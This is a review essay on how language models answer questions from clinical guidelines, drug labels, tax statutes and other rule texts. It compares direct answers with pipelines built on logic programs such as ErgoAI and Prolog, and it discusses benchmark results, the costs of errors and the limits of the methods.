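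The models answered 51% to 59% of multiple-choice questions about discharge summaries correctly with no notes, compared with 79% to 91% with the full record. When they had to write their own answers about the same summaries, their correctness scores without notes were below 10 out of 100. A model can therefore get credit on a multiple-choice test for reading a document it has never seen. The smaller models often scored higher than the larger ones when the relevant notes were missing, which AlMannaa and colleagues take as a sign of memorization. The smaller models may also have been more likely to guess.

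Reasoning helped on some questions. Given the full record, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 75.5 for correctness on open-ended questions that could require several discharge summaries, while Qwen2.5 32B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 67.9. The two scored nearly the same on questions about single notes, and QwQ scored slightly lower on multiple choice. A smaller reasoning model with medical training did not consistently do better than the general model it was based on. All four models are far behind current ones, so the pattern of results is more informative than the scores.

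Retrieval also had mixed effects. On records of more than 8,000 tokens, short retrieved passages improved the 32B model's answers about single notes. But they cut its multiple-choice accuracy on the discharge summaries from 90% to around 80%. Retrieving the whole notes that contained the best passages raised that accuracy to as much as 92%. Retrieving whole sections might also suit guidelines, because the section around a matching sentence is more likely to include the exceptions to that sentence.

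### Omitted conditions

The label for saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, sets a dose of 2.5 mg once daily for patients whose kidney function is below a stated threshold. The grading instructions for FDARxBench include an invented wrong answer that recommends 5 mg regardless of kidney function. A reader could catch that error by looking up the dose for patients with reduced kidney function. An answer that gave the standard dose without mentioning kidney function would be harder to catch, because everything it stated could be true.

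Even when a model answers by quoting a guideline exactly, it can still leave out important information. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answer 96 questions from a London hospital's guidelines by selecting text from them. One prompt asked for the smallest set of sentences that answered the question, including anything critical for safety. Clinicians rated 93.7% of the resulting answers relevant but found major omissions in 16.7% of all answers. For pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the answer gave the core treatment but left out a drug to protect the stomach and the follow-up with a heart specialist.

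Under another prompt, the model had to list the numbers of all relevant lines and include a line when in doubt. A program then copied out those lines. The clinicians found no major omissions in these answers, although 6.2% contained major unnecessary additions. One prompt was written for brevity and the other for coverage, so the instructions probably account for much of the difference. When users request a short answer, the model can leave out conditions they need.

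Newer models still omit things. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini's weaker results on tests and treatments came largely from missing steps, such as safety checks before treatment or therapies for a particular group of patients. Less than 1% of answers included an unsafe dose or a forbidden treatment, or missed a life-threatening sign. Doctors also omit steps. Nine primary care physicians matched the guidance in 50.5% of 200 scenarios, and in 70.0% after they read an AI recommendation and revised their plans. This is a poor comparison of doctors with models, because more than half the scenarios were outside ordinary primary care and the grading rewards exhaustive lists. The improvement does suggest that a model's answer can help a doctor notice omissions, even if that answer is also incomplete.

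### Answers from memory

A model may have learned an older or foreign version of the rule it is supposed to apply. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this with 630 scenarios based on recently revised guidance, and found that models often gave the superseded recommendation when they answered without the guideline in the prompt. Adding the revised guideline raised accuracy by 15 points on average. Adding the outdated one made every model score lower than it did with no guideline. Models therefore follow the document they receive, so it is important to supply the current edition.

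Where US and international guidance differed, the models scored 11.1 points lower on the international versions. Giving them the right edition of the guidance cut the gap to 5.4 points. Some answers to international cases mentioned the British health service and the emergency number 999 but applied diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the United States. British readers would find these local references reassuring even though the answers did not follow British practice.

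### Questions the document doesn't answer

The refusal questions in FDARxBench use terms that don't appear in the drug label, so a model should decline them. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 22.6% of them, while the other nine models averaged about 1%. It also declined the fewest answerable questions, so the same tendency to answer may have helped it on those and hurt it on the refusal questions. Missing information is probably harder to recognize in practice, because a label can discuss a drug's effect on the kidneys at length without giving a dose for a particular patient.

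Models also add unsupported details to answers that are otherwise correct. AlMannaa and colleagues examined 233 answers on which their automatic measures disagreed, all about discharge summaries, and this was the problem in 173 of them. Retrieval can make it harder to tell that information is missing, because a few passages don't show what the rest of the record contains. In several of the study's examples, the model was better at recognizing missing information when it had the full record, though the researchers call the evidence mixed.

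A fluent answer can hide all three failures, because nothing in the wording distinguishes a rule in the document from one the model remembered or made up. Citations help with two of them, since a reader who follows a citation can see that the passage contradicts the answer or doesn't support it. But citations, like a written chain of thought, don't point to a condition that the answer left out. A mistaken refusal is easier to see, since the reader gets no answer, but someone who asks whether a drug is safe with weak kidneys may take "the label doesn't mention this" as reassurance.

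## LOGicalThought: a graph and a logic program placed in the prompt

A logic program lists the conditions it uses, so a reader can compare them with the source text. LOGicalThought (Nananukul et al., October 2025) gives a language model such a program and a graph of the rules and facts before the model judges a claim. The researchers hoped this would make answers more accurate and let people trace the reasoning back to particular rules.

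### One claim from start to finish

In the paper's simplest worked example, the source text is a clinical trial report, and the claim is that infections were not the most common adverse events in the trial. The report contains results rather than rules, but the system handles both the same way.

Judging the claim takes five calls to a model. In the first, the model reads the report and copies the smallest set of passages needed to judge the claim, along with any related exceptions. For this claim it copied five lines, which show a total of five adverse events among 55 patients: two infections, and one case each of pain, muscle weakness and shortness of breath.

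In the second call, the model turns these lines into a graph with three parts. An ontology lists the concepts in the source text and how they relate, for example that infection is a kind of adverse event. A set of triples records the facts as subject, relation and object, such as "infections, count, 2". The third part is a list of plain-language questions whose answers should settle the claim. In this example there were four questions, each asking for the count of one event.

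The third call translates the graph into a program for ErgoAI, a logic programming system with built-in support for rules with exceptions. In the notation used for zelmorin, and with some names changed, the program is:

```
events(infection, 2)      events(dyspnea, 1)
events(pain, 1)           events(muscle_weakness, 1)

most_common(X)  if events(X, N) and not exceeded(N)
exceeded(N)     if events(Y, M) and M > N
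claim           if not most_common(infection)
```

The claim holds if infection is not the most common event. The selected lines don't define "most common", so the model had to. Under its definition, an event is the most common if no other event has a higher count, so two events tied for the highest count would both qualify. Someone else might have decided that neither did.

The next stage needs no model. A script corrects common syntax errors, and ErgoAI compiles the program. The system discards the facts and rules that don't compile and runs the queries on the rest. Nananukul and colleagues print the infections program without its answers, but the answers are easy to work out by hand. No count exceeds two, so infection is the most common event, and the attempt to prove the claim fails.

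In the fourth call, the model receives the claim, the graph, the program and any query answers, and writes a numbered analysis. The fifth call turns the analysis into one of the three labels, which here should be "contradiction". In the paper's algorithm, the model doesn't see the original passages at this point, but the appendix describes prompts that add the two contexts to the original input.

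### Exceptions in ErgoAI

Exceptions were a large part of the reason for choosing ErgoAI, though the infections program has none. Nananukul and colleagues show the model how to write one by giving it a rule that birds eat worms and a higher-ranked rule that penguins do not.

The language has two kinds of "not". The infections program uses negation as failure, so "not exceeded" means only that ErgoAI found no higher count. The penguin rule uses explicit negation to conclude that something is false. With negation as failure alone, a program could not distinguish a claim the rules prove false ("contradiction") from one they don't cover ("neutral").

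The program needs the line that sets the priority. *Encoding with Ergo Advanced*, a tutorial for the system, works through two rules with opposite conclusions. If neither has priority, they defeat each other and ErgoAI infers nothing. If one overrides the other, its conclusion follows. Without the line ranking the kidney rule above the default, the zelmorin program would therefore leave Ana's case undecided after her blood test, even though the guideline settles it.

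Other systems may resolve conflicts differently. According to *Defeasible Reasoning*, in the documentation for the related system Flora-2, researchers have proposed many logics for defeasible rules that differ in subtle ways, and different fields often need different ones. Anyone translating a statute should therefore also check whether the software settles conflicts between rules as a court would.

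### The rewritten claims

Nananukul and colleagues tested the system on 1,610 claims from four sources. They took 1,000 from ContractNLI (the set of non-disclosure agreements), 261 from the SARA tax cases, and 200 from BioMedNLI, where the task is to decide whether a clinical trial report entails or contradicts a statement. They wrote the remaining 149 by hand from the rulebook of Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game whose rules have exceptions and conditions much as a statute does. For example, a character may pass through an ally's space but may not choose to stop there.

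The claims in the existing benchmarks had become too easy for newer models. In a pilot study with basic prompting, these models scored 90% to 95% according to a footnote, though the appendix gives 81% to 90% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B on ContractNLI and BioMedNLI. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite claims to test negation, implication ("if this, then that") and exceptions ("this, unless that"). The new claims were much harder. With basic prompting, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 90.2% on the original ContractNLI claims to 62.7% on the rewritten ones.

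The rewritten claims are a weak test of whether a model can find exceptions in a rule text. In the claims about exceptions, the exception is part of the claim and need not appear in the rule text. One claim is that a provision on wages applies to Alice's payment to Bob unless she paid him in cryptocurrency. To judge it, a model has to work out whether the provision applies and whether the added condition holds, which is a different task from noticing an exception ten pages away from its rule.

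Some labels also depend on a debatable reading of "unless". The template assigns the label "contradiction" when the evidence shows that the added exception holds. But if a rule covers all payments except those in cash, and Alice paid in cash, the claim that the rule applies unless she paid in cash is still a fair summary of the law, and a model could reasonably accept it. One printed example shows the difficulty with "unless", using the claim that Alice owed $2,600 in tax unless her taxable income was $20,000. With LOGicalThought, the model correctly calculated tax of $2,599.50 on her actual income of $17,330, but its answer was that the claim was sound but misleading, which is not one of the labels.

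The researchers reviewed a sample of 100 rewritten claims by hand and found the labels consistent with the source texts. They also found that two older models, trained specifically for this kind of task, made more errors on the new claims than on the originals. The second check is less informative, because accuracy would also fall if the new claims were merely unclear.

### Gains in accuracy

Nananukul and colleagues compared LOGicalThought with four ordinary prompting methods: a prompt without the rule text, a basic prompt with it, a prompt with solved examples, and chain of thought. The six models they tested date from May 2024 to January 2025, so all are far behind current ones. Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best ordinary method and then of LOGicalThought.

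| Model | ContractNLI | SARA | BioMedNLI | Dungeons & Dragons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.2 / 53.4 | 65.1 / 72.4 | 63.5 / 68.0 | 73.8 / 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 / 50.4 | 65.1 / 69.7 | 67.5 / 76.0 | 64.4 / 69.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.3 / 66.9 | 74.0 / 74.0 | 73.5 / 78.0 | 89.3 / 90.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63.9 / 65.9 | 72.8 / 73.6 | 72.0 / 72.5 | 87.3 / 86.6 |
| o3-mini | 70.0 / 69.2 | 72.4 / 69.7 | 74.5 / 77.5 | 91.9 / 95.3 |
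| DeepSeek R1 | 70.1 / 70.2 | 65.5 / 72.4 | 76.0 / 73.5 | 93.3 / 95.3 |

The researchers report an average gain of 4.4% over the best ordinary method and 11.8% over the average of all four. Their table of scores gives smaller average gains of 2.9 points over the best method in each pair and 9.4 points over the average of the four. The second figure is generous because one of the four methods withholds the rule text. Excluding that method reduces the gain to 6.2 points. The fairest single figure is probably LOGicalThought's 4.6-point gain over chain of thought, the ordinary method with the best average.

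The two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gained an average of 6.2 points over their best ordinary method, while the other four gained 1.3. LOGicalThought did worse in four of the 24 comparisons, including those for o3-mini on ContractNLI and SARA. If the benefit keeps shrinking as models improve, current models would gain little on claims like these.

Many of the differences are also small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. The standard error is about 1.5 points for most scores on ContractNLI and about 3 on SARA and BioMedNLI. If the two scores in each pair were independent, LOGicalThought's lead would exceed twice the standard error of the difference in only two of the 24 comparisons, both with the small models on ContractNLI. That test is too strict because both methods judged the same claims, so a claim-by-claim comparison would be more precise. LOGicalThought also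 scored higher than the best of four rivals in 20 of the 24 comparisons, which is some evidence of a real gain. A modest gain for these models seems likely, but the figures for individual models and tests are too uncertain to mean much.

The results for exceptions are surprisingly weak, given that ErgoAI's main appeal was its handling of them. LOGicalThought's largest gain on any test was 13.2 points for implication, 10.2 for negation and 5.5 for exceptions. On ContractNLI, which supplied 314 of the 501 claims about exceptions, LOGicalThought scored 0.8 points below the best ordinary method on those claims.

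### Graph, program or both

The researchers report that the graph alone improved on chain of thought by 0.5%, the program alone by 2.4%, and the two together by 7.4%. These percentages are relative to the chain-of-thought scores. In points, the gains are 0.2, 1.2 and 4.6.

The model did far better with both the graph and the program than with either alone. This is odd, because the model writes the program from the graph, so the program should add little new information. On BioMedNLI, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% with chain of thought, 64.0% with the graph and 61.5% with the program, but 76.0% with both. Perhaps the model can use one to correct errors in the other. The graph also keeps facts and rules that the system dropped from the program because they didn't compile. But with only 200 claims, chance could explain part of the improvement.

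Nananukul and colleagues conclude that the program contributes more than the graph. They may be right, but the difference averages only about one point. On BioMedNLI and Dungeons & Dragons, the graph alone beat the program alone in six of the 12 comparisons.

None of the variants gave the model only the selected passages in plain prose. That comparison would help show whether the gain comes from the formal notation or from discarding irrelevant text. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the models in FDARxBench did much better with the relevant passages of a drug label than with the whole label. The five calls also let a model do more work on each claim than a single prompt does, which can raise accuracy by itself.

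### Judging the reasoning

To check whether the reasoning had improved along with the labels, the researchers had a language model sort the steps into types, such as looking up a fact or applying a rule. On average, models applied a rule 1.08 times per answer with chain of thought and 2.66 times with LOGicalThought. The number of facts they looked up hardly changed. So the models referred to the rules in their prompts, but the count doesn't show whether they chose the right rules or applied them properly.

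The language model also judged whether each line of reasoning was correct, using claims on which the two methods gave different labels. LOGicalThought gave the correct label 54% of the time and chain of thought 46%. In 48% of LOGicalThought's answers, both the reasoning and the label were correct. In another 28%, the model accepted the reasoning but the label was wrong, compared with 41% for chain of thought.

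Still, this means more than a third of the LOGicalThought reasoning that the judge marked correct ended in a wrong label, even though correct reasoning from the right rules and facts should lead to the right one. Perhaps the judge was too lenient, some reference labels were wrong, or models often failed to turn a good analysis into the matching label. The judge's verdicts are therefore poor evidence that the reasoning was sound.

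A correct label could also follow bad reasoning. In one printed comparison, GPT-4o mini was given a question about family relationships in tax law. With chain of thought, it correctly inferred that Alice was the child of Bob's brother but gave the wrong label. With LOGicalThought, it gave the right label, even though its reasoning mixed up the relationships and concluded that the matter was ambiguous.

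### What a reader can check

LOGicalThought lets a reader inspect the selected passages, the graph, the program and the query answers, which is much more than a direct answer provides. But no stage of the pipeline tests whether the program means the same thing as the source text. The researchers call the compiled program "verified", which here means only that ErgoAI accepted its syntax. Two of the three example programs they print misstate the rules.

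One of these concerns who counts as a relative for tax purposes. The claim is that Alice bears a relationship to Bob under section 152(d)(2)(D) of the tax code unless Bob is Charlie's brother. The facts are that Alice is Charlie's child and Bob is Charlie's sibling, so Alice is Bob's niece. Somewhat simplified, the program is:

```
clause_D(X, Y)  if child_of(X, P) and sibling_of(Y, P)
clause_B(X, Y)  if child_of(X, P) and sibling_of(Y, P)
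related(X, Y)   if clause_D(X, Y) or clause_B(X, Y)

default:    related(alice, bob)      if child_of(alice, charlie)

and sibling_of(bob, charlie)
exception:  not related(alice, bob)  if sibling_of(bob, charlie)

priority:   exception > default
```

In the text of section 152 on GovInfo, the US government's site for official publications, clause (D) covers stepparents and clause (B) covers siblings. The program treats both as covering a sibling's children, who come under clause (E). The program's exception comes from the word "unless" in the claim, not from the statute. Under that exception Alice is not related to Bob, although under clause (E) she is. The program's query is also wrong, because it tests whether Alice is related to Bob under any clause, while the claim is only about (D).

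The Dungeons & Dragons program has a similar fault. The claim is that a character, Nyssa, may end her move in an ally's space unless her speed is zero. The passage the model selected says that a character may not choose to end a move in any other creature's space. But the program contains a rule that lets any creature do so if its speed is above zero. That rule restates the claim, so the model that writes the label receives the claim as if it were part of the rulebook.

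The printed prompts suggest why this happened. The template for writing the program includes the graph and its questions but not the selected passages. In the tax example, the ontology records that (D) is a clause of section 152(d)(2) but not that it concerns stepparents. In the game example, it records Nyssa's size and speed but no rule about where she may stop. The model apparently had to make up the missing rules. Adding the selected passages to the prompt would be easy and might prevent some of these errors.

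A reader with the statute or rulebook can find such mistakes in a few minutes. Missing rules are harder to notice. Suppose the zelmorin program has a misplaced bracket in its kidney rule, and the system drops the rule because it doesn't compile. The remaining program runs without errors and recommends the drug to a patient with poor kidneys. Nananukul and colleagues recognize that dropping lines can lose important information, so they give the model the whole remaining program as well as the query answers. That helps if a query failed, but it doesn't restore the kidney rule. With a list of the discarded lines, a reader would at least know where to look.

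If the model misses an exception when it selects passages, the exception will be missing from both the graph and the program. In the infections example, a reader can check the selection because the four counts add up to the stated total of five. Statutes rarely provide a total, so a reader has to check the full text to be sure that nothing is missing.

Even a perfect program doesn't guarantee the right label, because the model can ignore what ErgoAI derived. ErgoAI's query answers could often determine the label without the model, since each label depends on what follows from the rules and facts. Letting the model decide could still help, because it may detect that a program is incomplete. But the results include no score for ErgoAI's answers alone, so they don't show how often the programs were right or whether the models corrected more errors than they introduced.

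## Tax returns: what a solver does to the cost of errors

In LOGicalThought, the model chose the final label, whereas Jurayj and colleagues' Prolog experiments on US income tax used the figure the program calculated as the answer. Their system abstained if the program failed to run. People lose money if they overpay their taxes and may owe a penalty if they underpay, so the researchers could ask whether a system that gets fewer cases right might still do less harm.

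### The SARA statutes and cases

They used SARA, the tax dataset that Holzenberger and colleagues built. Its rule text is nine sections of the US tax code, which cover tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions and the unemployment tax that employers pay. Holzenberger's team cut the sections to about 16 pages by removing rare provisions, ambiguities and references to the rest of the code. The shortened text still has 50 provisions that contain an exception or require the reader to substitute one term for another.

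Its 376 handwritten cases are usually about four sentences long. Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 that ask for an amount of tax. The answers range from $0 to $2.2 million, with a median of $17,400 and a mean of about $81,700.

Each case also has a Prolog version. For example, the marriage of Alice and Bob on January 24, 1993 becomes four facts. One records the marriage with the predicate `marriage_`, two name Alice and Bob as the spouses, and the last gives the date it began. The question of how much tax Alice has to pay in 2017 becomes the query `tax(alice, 2017, Amount)`, and Prolog computes `Amount`.

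OpenAI used a SARA case when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. A married couple had a joint income of $78,981 and a standard deduction of $24,000, and GPT-4 calculated their 2018 tax as $10,597.68. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) explains that this matches SARA's answer but not the 2018 law, because SARA's edited statutes contain tax rates from the 1990s. Under those rates, the couple pays 15% on the first $36,900 of taxable income and 28% on the rest. When the researchers put the 2018 rates in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the correct figure, $6,216.72.

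GPT-4 came within a dollar of SARA's answer in 31 of the 100 tax cases. It was off by at least 10% in 22 cases, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues read its reasoning in each of those. Every error was a misreading of the statutes, so a solver that only took over the arithmetic would have fixed none of these cases.

### Three ways to calculate the tax

Jurayj and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, the model calculates the answer directly. In the second, it writes a new program for each case, encoding both the rules and the facts. In the third, people have already encoded the rules, and the model adds only the facts. For this third method, a small model, o4-mini, picks the five most similar of the other 99 cases, and the translating model gets their Prolog versions as examples. The examples help because the facts have to use the same predicates as the rules. If the model writes `married(alice,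 bob)` and the rules use `marriage_`, the solver will not find the marriage.

The third method also leaves much less to check for each taxpayer. An accountant can review the encoded rules once, and after that only the facts of each case need checking against the taxpayer's documents. With the second method, someone would have to compare a newly written set of rules with the statutes for every taxpayer.

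The researchers used SARA's second release, introduced in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021). An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference to the nearest dollar. The table shows correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions out of 100.

| Model | Direct calculation | Model encodes rules and facts | People encoded the rules |
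|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |

These models date from December 2024 to August 2025. When they had to encode the rules themselves, only o3 got more cases right than when it answered directly. Smaller models could hardly do it, and one reasoning model with 32 billion parameters produced a usable program in three out of 100 cases.

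Most of the models did much better with hand-encoded rules. DeepSeek-V3 went from 11 to 78 correct answers, but R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, only went from 38 to 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning may make a model worse at the simpler task of copying a style of translation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the encoded rules from that of the five examples, because the models always received both.

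### The price of a wrong return

To compare the methods by the harm they would do, the researchers gave each outcome a cost:

```
tax overstated                        the full overstatement
tax understated, above the threshold  20% of the understatement
tax understated, up to the threshold  $0
no answer                             $270

threshold = $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever is larger
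```

The 20% is the penalty in US law for a substantial understatement of tax. The $270 is the US tax agency's estimate of what an average American spends on filing a return, and it stands for the cost of hiring a human preparer. Jurayj and colleagues call the average cost per case the break-even price. A company that paid for all its customers' errors and abstentions would have to charge at least that much.

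Dana, an invented taxpayer, owes $12,000, so her threshold is $5,000. An answer of $14,500 costs her the $2,500 she overpays, but an answer of $9,500 costs nothing because the $2,500 understatement is below her threshold. Eli, also invented, owes $80,000, so his threshold is $8,000. An answer of $70,000 understates his tax by $10,000 and costs 20% of that, or $2,000. An abstention would cost $270. A system that answered $14,500 for Dana and abstained on Eli's return would have a break-even price of $1,385, the average of $2,500 and $270.

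Abstaining is worthwhile when the expected cost of answering exceeds $270. If every error were a $2,500 overpayment, like Dana's, abstaining would be worthwhile once more than about 11% of answers were wrong.

### Fewer right answers at a lower price

The table gives the break-even prices, with the researchers' 90% margins of error.

| Model | Direct calculation | Model encodes rules and facts | People encoded the rules |
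|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $299 ± 288 | $123 ± 29 | $16 ± 10 |
| o3 | $6,432 ± 2,638 | $47 ± 22 | $60 ± 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | $533 ± 493 | $229 ± 152 | $248 ± 342 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $304 ± 226 | $250 ± 85 | $379 ± 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $739 ± 475 | $2,099 ± 1,254 | $469 ± 273 |

A system that abstained on every case would cost $270 per case. GPT-5's direct answers cost slightly more than that, even though 76% were right. When it wrote Prolog, it was right on only 53% of cases, but the cost fell to $123 per case. The 34 abstentions account for $92 of this and the errors for the other $31. Each of the 13 wrong answers therefore cost about $240, compared with about $1,250 for each of the 24 wrong direct answers.

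With Prolog, GPT-5's abstentions removed wrong answers only slightly better than chance. Withholding 34 of its direct answers at random would have left about 50 right and 16 wrong, compared with 53 and 13 with Prolog. Most of the saving therefore came from cheaper errors. The size of that saving is uncertain, because the margin for the direct answers runs from about $11 to $587.

The evidence for o3 is much stronger. Its 44 wrong direct answers cost an average of about $14,600 each, while its 15 wrong Prolog answers cost an average of about $140 each. o3 also got more cases right with Prolog. For DeepSeek R1, Prolog halved the number of correct answers and lowered the price, but the drop in price was well within the margins of error. DeepSeek-V3 did worse on both measures with Prolog.

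A system can also get a low price by refusing nearly every case, so the price means little without the number of cases answered. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's reasoning had a price of $266, but it answered only three cases, two of them correctly.

### Requiring two answers to agree

Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two separate attempts by the same model produced the same figure. With hand-encoded rules, GPT-4.1 went from 87 correct and 8 wrong answers to 81 correct and 5 wrong. The price dropped from $248 to $40 because the errors that disappeared included the expensive ones.

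For GPT-5 the same check raised the price from $15.78 to $29.28. (In their discussion, the researchers attribute the $15.78 to agreeing answers, but in their results it is the figure for single attempts.) The check sent five more cases to a human preparer, but the remaining errors still cost $228 in total over the 100 cases. The errors in GPT-4.1's agreeing answers also cost $228, so the two models may well have made the same costly mistake, which the check can't catch if a model makes it every time.

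Requiring two different methods to agree is a stricter check than using one method twice. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the answer from hand-encoded rules, the system answered 47 cases, all correctly, and abstained on the other 53, for a price of $143.

Checking that two answers agree can also work without a solver. When DeepSeek R1 answered each case directly twice and abstained unless the answers matched, it got 66 cases right and 12 wrong and abstained on 22, at a cost of $94 ± 60 per case. No method using Prolog cost this little for either DeepSeek model. Some of Prolog's apparent benefit may therefore come from giving the system a reason to abstain. But the same check was not enough for o3, which still cost $3,472 per case.

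### What the prices leave out

The formula's greatest weakness is that it assigns no cost to small understatements. In one of the pairings, GPT-5 gave two wrong answers and abstained 48 times, and its break-even price was exactly the cost of the abstentions, so both wrong answers must have been understatements below the threshold. The taxpayers would still owe the missing tax, perhaps with interest. A system that reported one dollar less than the true tax on every return would have a break-even price of zero. GPT-5's nine wrong answers with hand-encoded rules cost only $25 each on average, so the $16 figure mainly suggests that its errors were rarely large overpayments.

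The tax amounts in SARA are also unusual. The average is nearly five times the median, so a few very large returns can determine a method's price, which helps explain the wide margins. The $270 for an abstention, by contrast, is an estimate for an average filer.

Another reason the results with hand-encoded rules are favorable is that those rules belong to the same program that defines SARA's correct answers, so they can't disagree with the reference. A company encoding the real tax code would make some mistakes and would have to pay for the work. Direct File, the government's free filing service, took more than two years and $16 million to build, according to *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026).

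SARA has been on the internet since 2020, with the answers in the same files as the cases. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested for memorization with multiple-choice questions in which models had to pick the original wording of a case from among paraphrases. They also built SARA+, a new version with changed numbers in the rules and the cases. They concluded that memorization partly inflates the scores of models that answer directly, and that systems with a solver hold up better when the rules change. The second finding is less surprising given that the solver received a Prolog version of the changed rules that matched the reference answers, whereas a model answering directly had to apply the changes from the text.

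### Newer models on SARA

Direct answers to SARA's tax questions have become much more accurate. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models on 91 SARA cases. GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model, came within 10% of the right answer in 97% of cases and within 1% in 88%. Three other reasoning models came within 10% in 89% to 93% of cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without reasoning first, did so in only 30% and 18%.

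The same models often failed to detect contradictory facts. The researchers added contradictory sentences to the cases, such as one saying that a couple who files separately also files jointly. The four accurate models abstained in at most 15% of these cases, and in 63% to 76% they returned the answer to the original case. When prompted separately to check only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Using that check to block answers lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases by at most about 5 points.

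Prolog would not necessarily abstain automatically when facts contradict each other. A program can contain both the fact that a taxpayer files jointly and the fact that the same taxpayer files separately, and it will still run unless someone has written a rule that forbids the combination.

A model can also use software without formalizing the law. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models search the statutes with ordinary file tools and do arithmetic in Python. They tested the models on 35 hard SARA cases from *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares direct answers with Prolog. With the better of two main setups, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 60% with its reasoning mode off. The largest Qwen3.5 model rose from 53% to 77%, but the smallest fell from 34% to 11%. Some of the losses among open models occurred because the researchers counted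 cases unfinished after ten minutes as wrong.

### Programs for real tax forms

Real returns are harder than SARA because an error on one line can carry into every line that depends on it. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave models complete data for 51 fairly simple, invented federal returns. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on only 32% of them. One common error was to compute the tax from percentage brackets when the instructions require a lookup table. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, the brackets give $2,789 and the table gives $2,792.

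Current models still make many errors when they complete returns themselves. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests models on 55 invented returns for 2025. The model has to ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64.0% of the returns without an error in any checked field, the best result of nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right most often, on 81.8% of the returns.

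Han and colleagues had models write a program for the tax forms once, then used it for every taxpayer. Each line of a form becomes a small function that a reader can compare with the official instructions. One function caps the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000 and lowers the cap by 30% of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. At an income of $550,000, the cap is $25,000. The system ran each draft on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program written by people, and had the model fix any mismatches. In the researchers' proposed method, the model rewrote only the functions behind the wrong lines, while in the alternative, called self-debugging, the model revised the whole program using feedback from running it.

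They then tested the finished programs on the TaxCalcBench returns, which the system had not seen during repair. The table shows the percentage of 2025 returns with every line correct.

| Model | Direct | Direct with web search | Program, first draft | Program, self-debugging | Program, line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
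| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |

Judging by the percentages, the direct methods seem to have been tested on 50 returns and the programs on 40, so the comparison may not be exact. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and the models tested were current in the autumn of 2026. Tax forms suit this approach particularly well. Their instructions are written line by line for ordinary people, which leaves less room for misreading than a statute does. The taxpayer's facts also come as labeled data, so they don't have to be translated from prose.

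Repair could make a program worse. GPT-6's first draft got every 2024 return right, but its self-debugged version got only 86.3% right.

Han and colleagues also compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with hand-written reference versions, using formal proofs to check whether each pair always gives the same result. 43 pairs matched. Opus had made the error in six of the other seven, and the seventh mismatch came from a mistake in the reference version, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. Test returns can easily miss such errors because each return follows only some of a program's branches. The returns used for repair covered 44% of the branches and the final test returns about 73%, so even a program with a perfect score could contain a wrong rule for a less common kind of household.

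## DeonticBench: the same legal questions answered directly and through Prolog

Tax suits a solver because so much of it is arithmetic. Other rules raise other kinds of questions, such as which court hears evictions, or whether someone broke an agreement badly enough to forfeit a bond. DeonticBench, which Dou and colleagues released in April 2026, extends the comparison of direct answers and Prolog to several such kinds of rules. ("Deontic" means concerned with what rules require, permit or forbid.) The benchmark has 6,232 tasks in five parts, and most of the comparison uses a small, hard subset of each part.

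| Part | What the model must decide | Tasks | Hard subset | Mean tokens of rule text, all / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | How much tax a person owes | 100 | 35 | 6,118 / 6,118 |
| Tax claims | Whether a claim follows from the statute | 276 | 30 | 6,118 / 6,118 |
| Baggage | What a flight costs with all its bags | 300 | 80 | 3,626 / 3,626 |
| Housing | Yes or no to a question about a state's law | 5,314 | 78 | 2,219 / 588 |
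| Immigration | Whether to accept or dismiss an appeal | 242 | 28 | 436 / 369 |

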